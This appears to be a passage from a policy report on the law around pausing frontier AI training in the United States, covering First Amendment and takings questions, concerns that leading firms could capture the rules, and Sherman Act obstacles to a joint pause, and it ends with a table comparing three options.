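Rinehart complained in 2024 that supporters of a pause had hardly discussed what law would allow one. Neither the president's emergency powers nor the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct some private industry, clearly permits an order to stop training. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, and developers could argue that it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on his encryption software, and a federal appeals court accepted that code could be speech. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley*. The Brookings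 scholar John Villasenor has suggested that the First Amendment might also protect training a model on lawfully obtained data, but no court has tested the idea.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a carefully written law could survive a First Amendment challenge. They expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech but probably not model weights, and note that *Bernstein* is not binding. Courts would probably treat a rule requiring approval before release as an administrative licensing scheme, which the Constitution allows with procedural safeguards. Secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

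Their larger worry about approval rules is administrative law. An agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of such economic importance, and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. A statutory limit on computing power would avoid some of these difficulties, since it would govern the use of machines without restricting what researchers may write.

Developers could also demand compensation for chips they were not allowed to use. The closest precedent favours the government. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A temporary limit with a stated purpose is easier to defend than an indefinite one.

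The greater danger for a pause is that a judge could suspend it while the case went ahead, as one quickly blocked the Defense Department's label against Anthropic. Developers could then train for months even if the government eventually won.

### Capture by leading firms

Critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown want to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition can drive companies to cut corners, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to go public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this danger to letting makers of new drugs write the approval rules for generics. Karpf's question of who should set the pace is worth asking whatever Amodei's motives are.

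An X post written from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, replies that the company tries to slow the leaders and spare their challengers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts companies below $500 million, and Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would restrain only the best models. Such a rule would reduce the leaders' advantage, so it would be a poor way to build a monopoly.

That reply works for a threshold that applies only at the frontier. It works less well for a full joint pause, which would freeze the current ranking, or for licensing costs that a small company cannot spread over many sales. The GDPR evidence is a reason to take those costs seriously. Congress could reduce the danger by setting the threshold itself, paying for independent tests and publishing the results. It should not let the companies choose their own inspectors. David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto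 czar until March, has already questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example.

### How antitrust law stands in the way

Unclear law has discouraged cooperation on slowing frontier AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements to restrict output usually fall into this group, and a joint pause is an agreement to develop and sell fewer models.

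Felstead applies the law to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

| Version of the pause | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing; each decides alone under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to test models, notify one another and stop | High; a court could find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them to stop if one model fails | Uncertain; a court might apply the rule of reason |
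| Legal requirement | Obeying the law | None |

The features that would make a private pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also be evidence of an agreement. Even under the rule of reason, developers could lose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding endangered public safety, and held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

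Uncertainty over antitrust law deters AI companies from agreeing to slow down, but uncertainty over copyright law does not deter them from training new models. A new model may bring a lead worth billions, so a developer accepts the legal risk of training it. An agreement to slow down brings no revenue, so even a modest chance of triple damages can be enough to stop it. By discouraging such agreements, antitrust uncertainty makes AI development faster.

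In September 2026, Amodei asked Washington to mediate between competitors or give them a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could coordinate on safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down, but should stop asking for permission to "form a cartel" and for an approval system that would supersede product liability. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

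Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Sacks's encouragement would not protect the companies, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of a presidential adviser's views. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal pact to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing a slowdown at all.

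Sacks has a better argument on product liability. Approval can weaken the right to sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many suits over its safety. If an AI regulator approved a dangerous model by mistake, its victims might get no compensation. But Congress can write a law that requires approval and keeps the right to sue. The SAFE AI Act would let the government block models and would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Liability alone is a weak safeguard against a disaster too large for any developer to pay for, and it doesn't help competitors stop together.

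Officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

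A general antitrust exemption may be unnecessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But sharing test methods is much safer legally than agreeing to stop. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has also allowed companies to lobby together for laws that limit competition, so they can lawfully ask Congress for a mandatory pause even though agreeing on a private one might be illegal. A mandatory pause would also remove the antitrust problem, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring.

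### The three options compared

The table scores three options on the criteria from the start of the report, and the last row adds how close each option is to existing. The one-country pause is a one-year halt, under US law, to training models and using them internally for research. The joint pause applies the same terms to the United States and China, with effective inspections. The scores are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and those for the two pauses are less certain because nobody has tried either.

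| Yardstick | Unclear law | One-country pause | Verified joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows development | Weak: developers kept training while suits and orders were pending | Strong at home, if courts let it stand | Strong, since it covers the leading developers in both countries |
| Delays the frontier | Weak: no visible delay so far | Moderate: about 3 to 10 months if Chinese developers work independently | Strong: up to a year for the next level of capability |
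| Lasts | Weak: late releases in Europe became rare within about three years | Moderate: stored-up chips recover part of the delay unless the law limits the restart | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Keeps work from moving abroad | Moderate: few developers have left, but they also had little reason to | Weak to moderate: a clear ban is a reason to build abroad, though chip controls would make it harder | Strong between the two countries; weaker if others host the work |
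| Keeps less careful developers from taking over | Moderate: small firms suffer most, but a ruling against training would help foreign rivals | Weak once the halt outlasts the lead | Strong, if it also covers developers just behind the frontier |
| Shifts effort to safety research | Weak: a settlement pays the plaintiffs | Moderate: depends on the terms | Moderate to strong: companies can spend the time without losing ground, if the terms require it |
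| Exists or could start soon | Strong: already in force | Weak: no bill has passed | Very weak: no agreement and no proven inspections |
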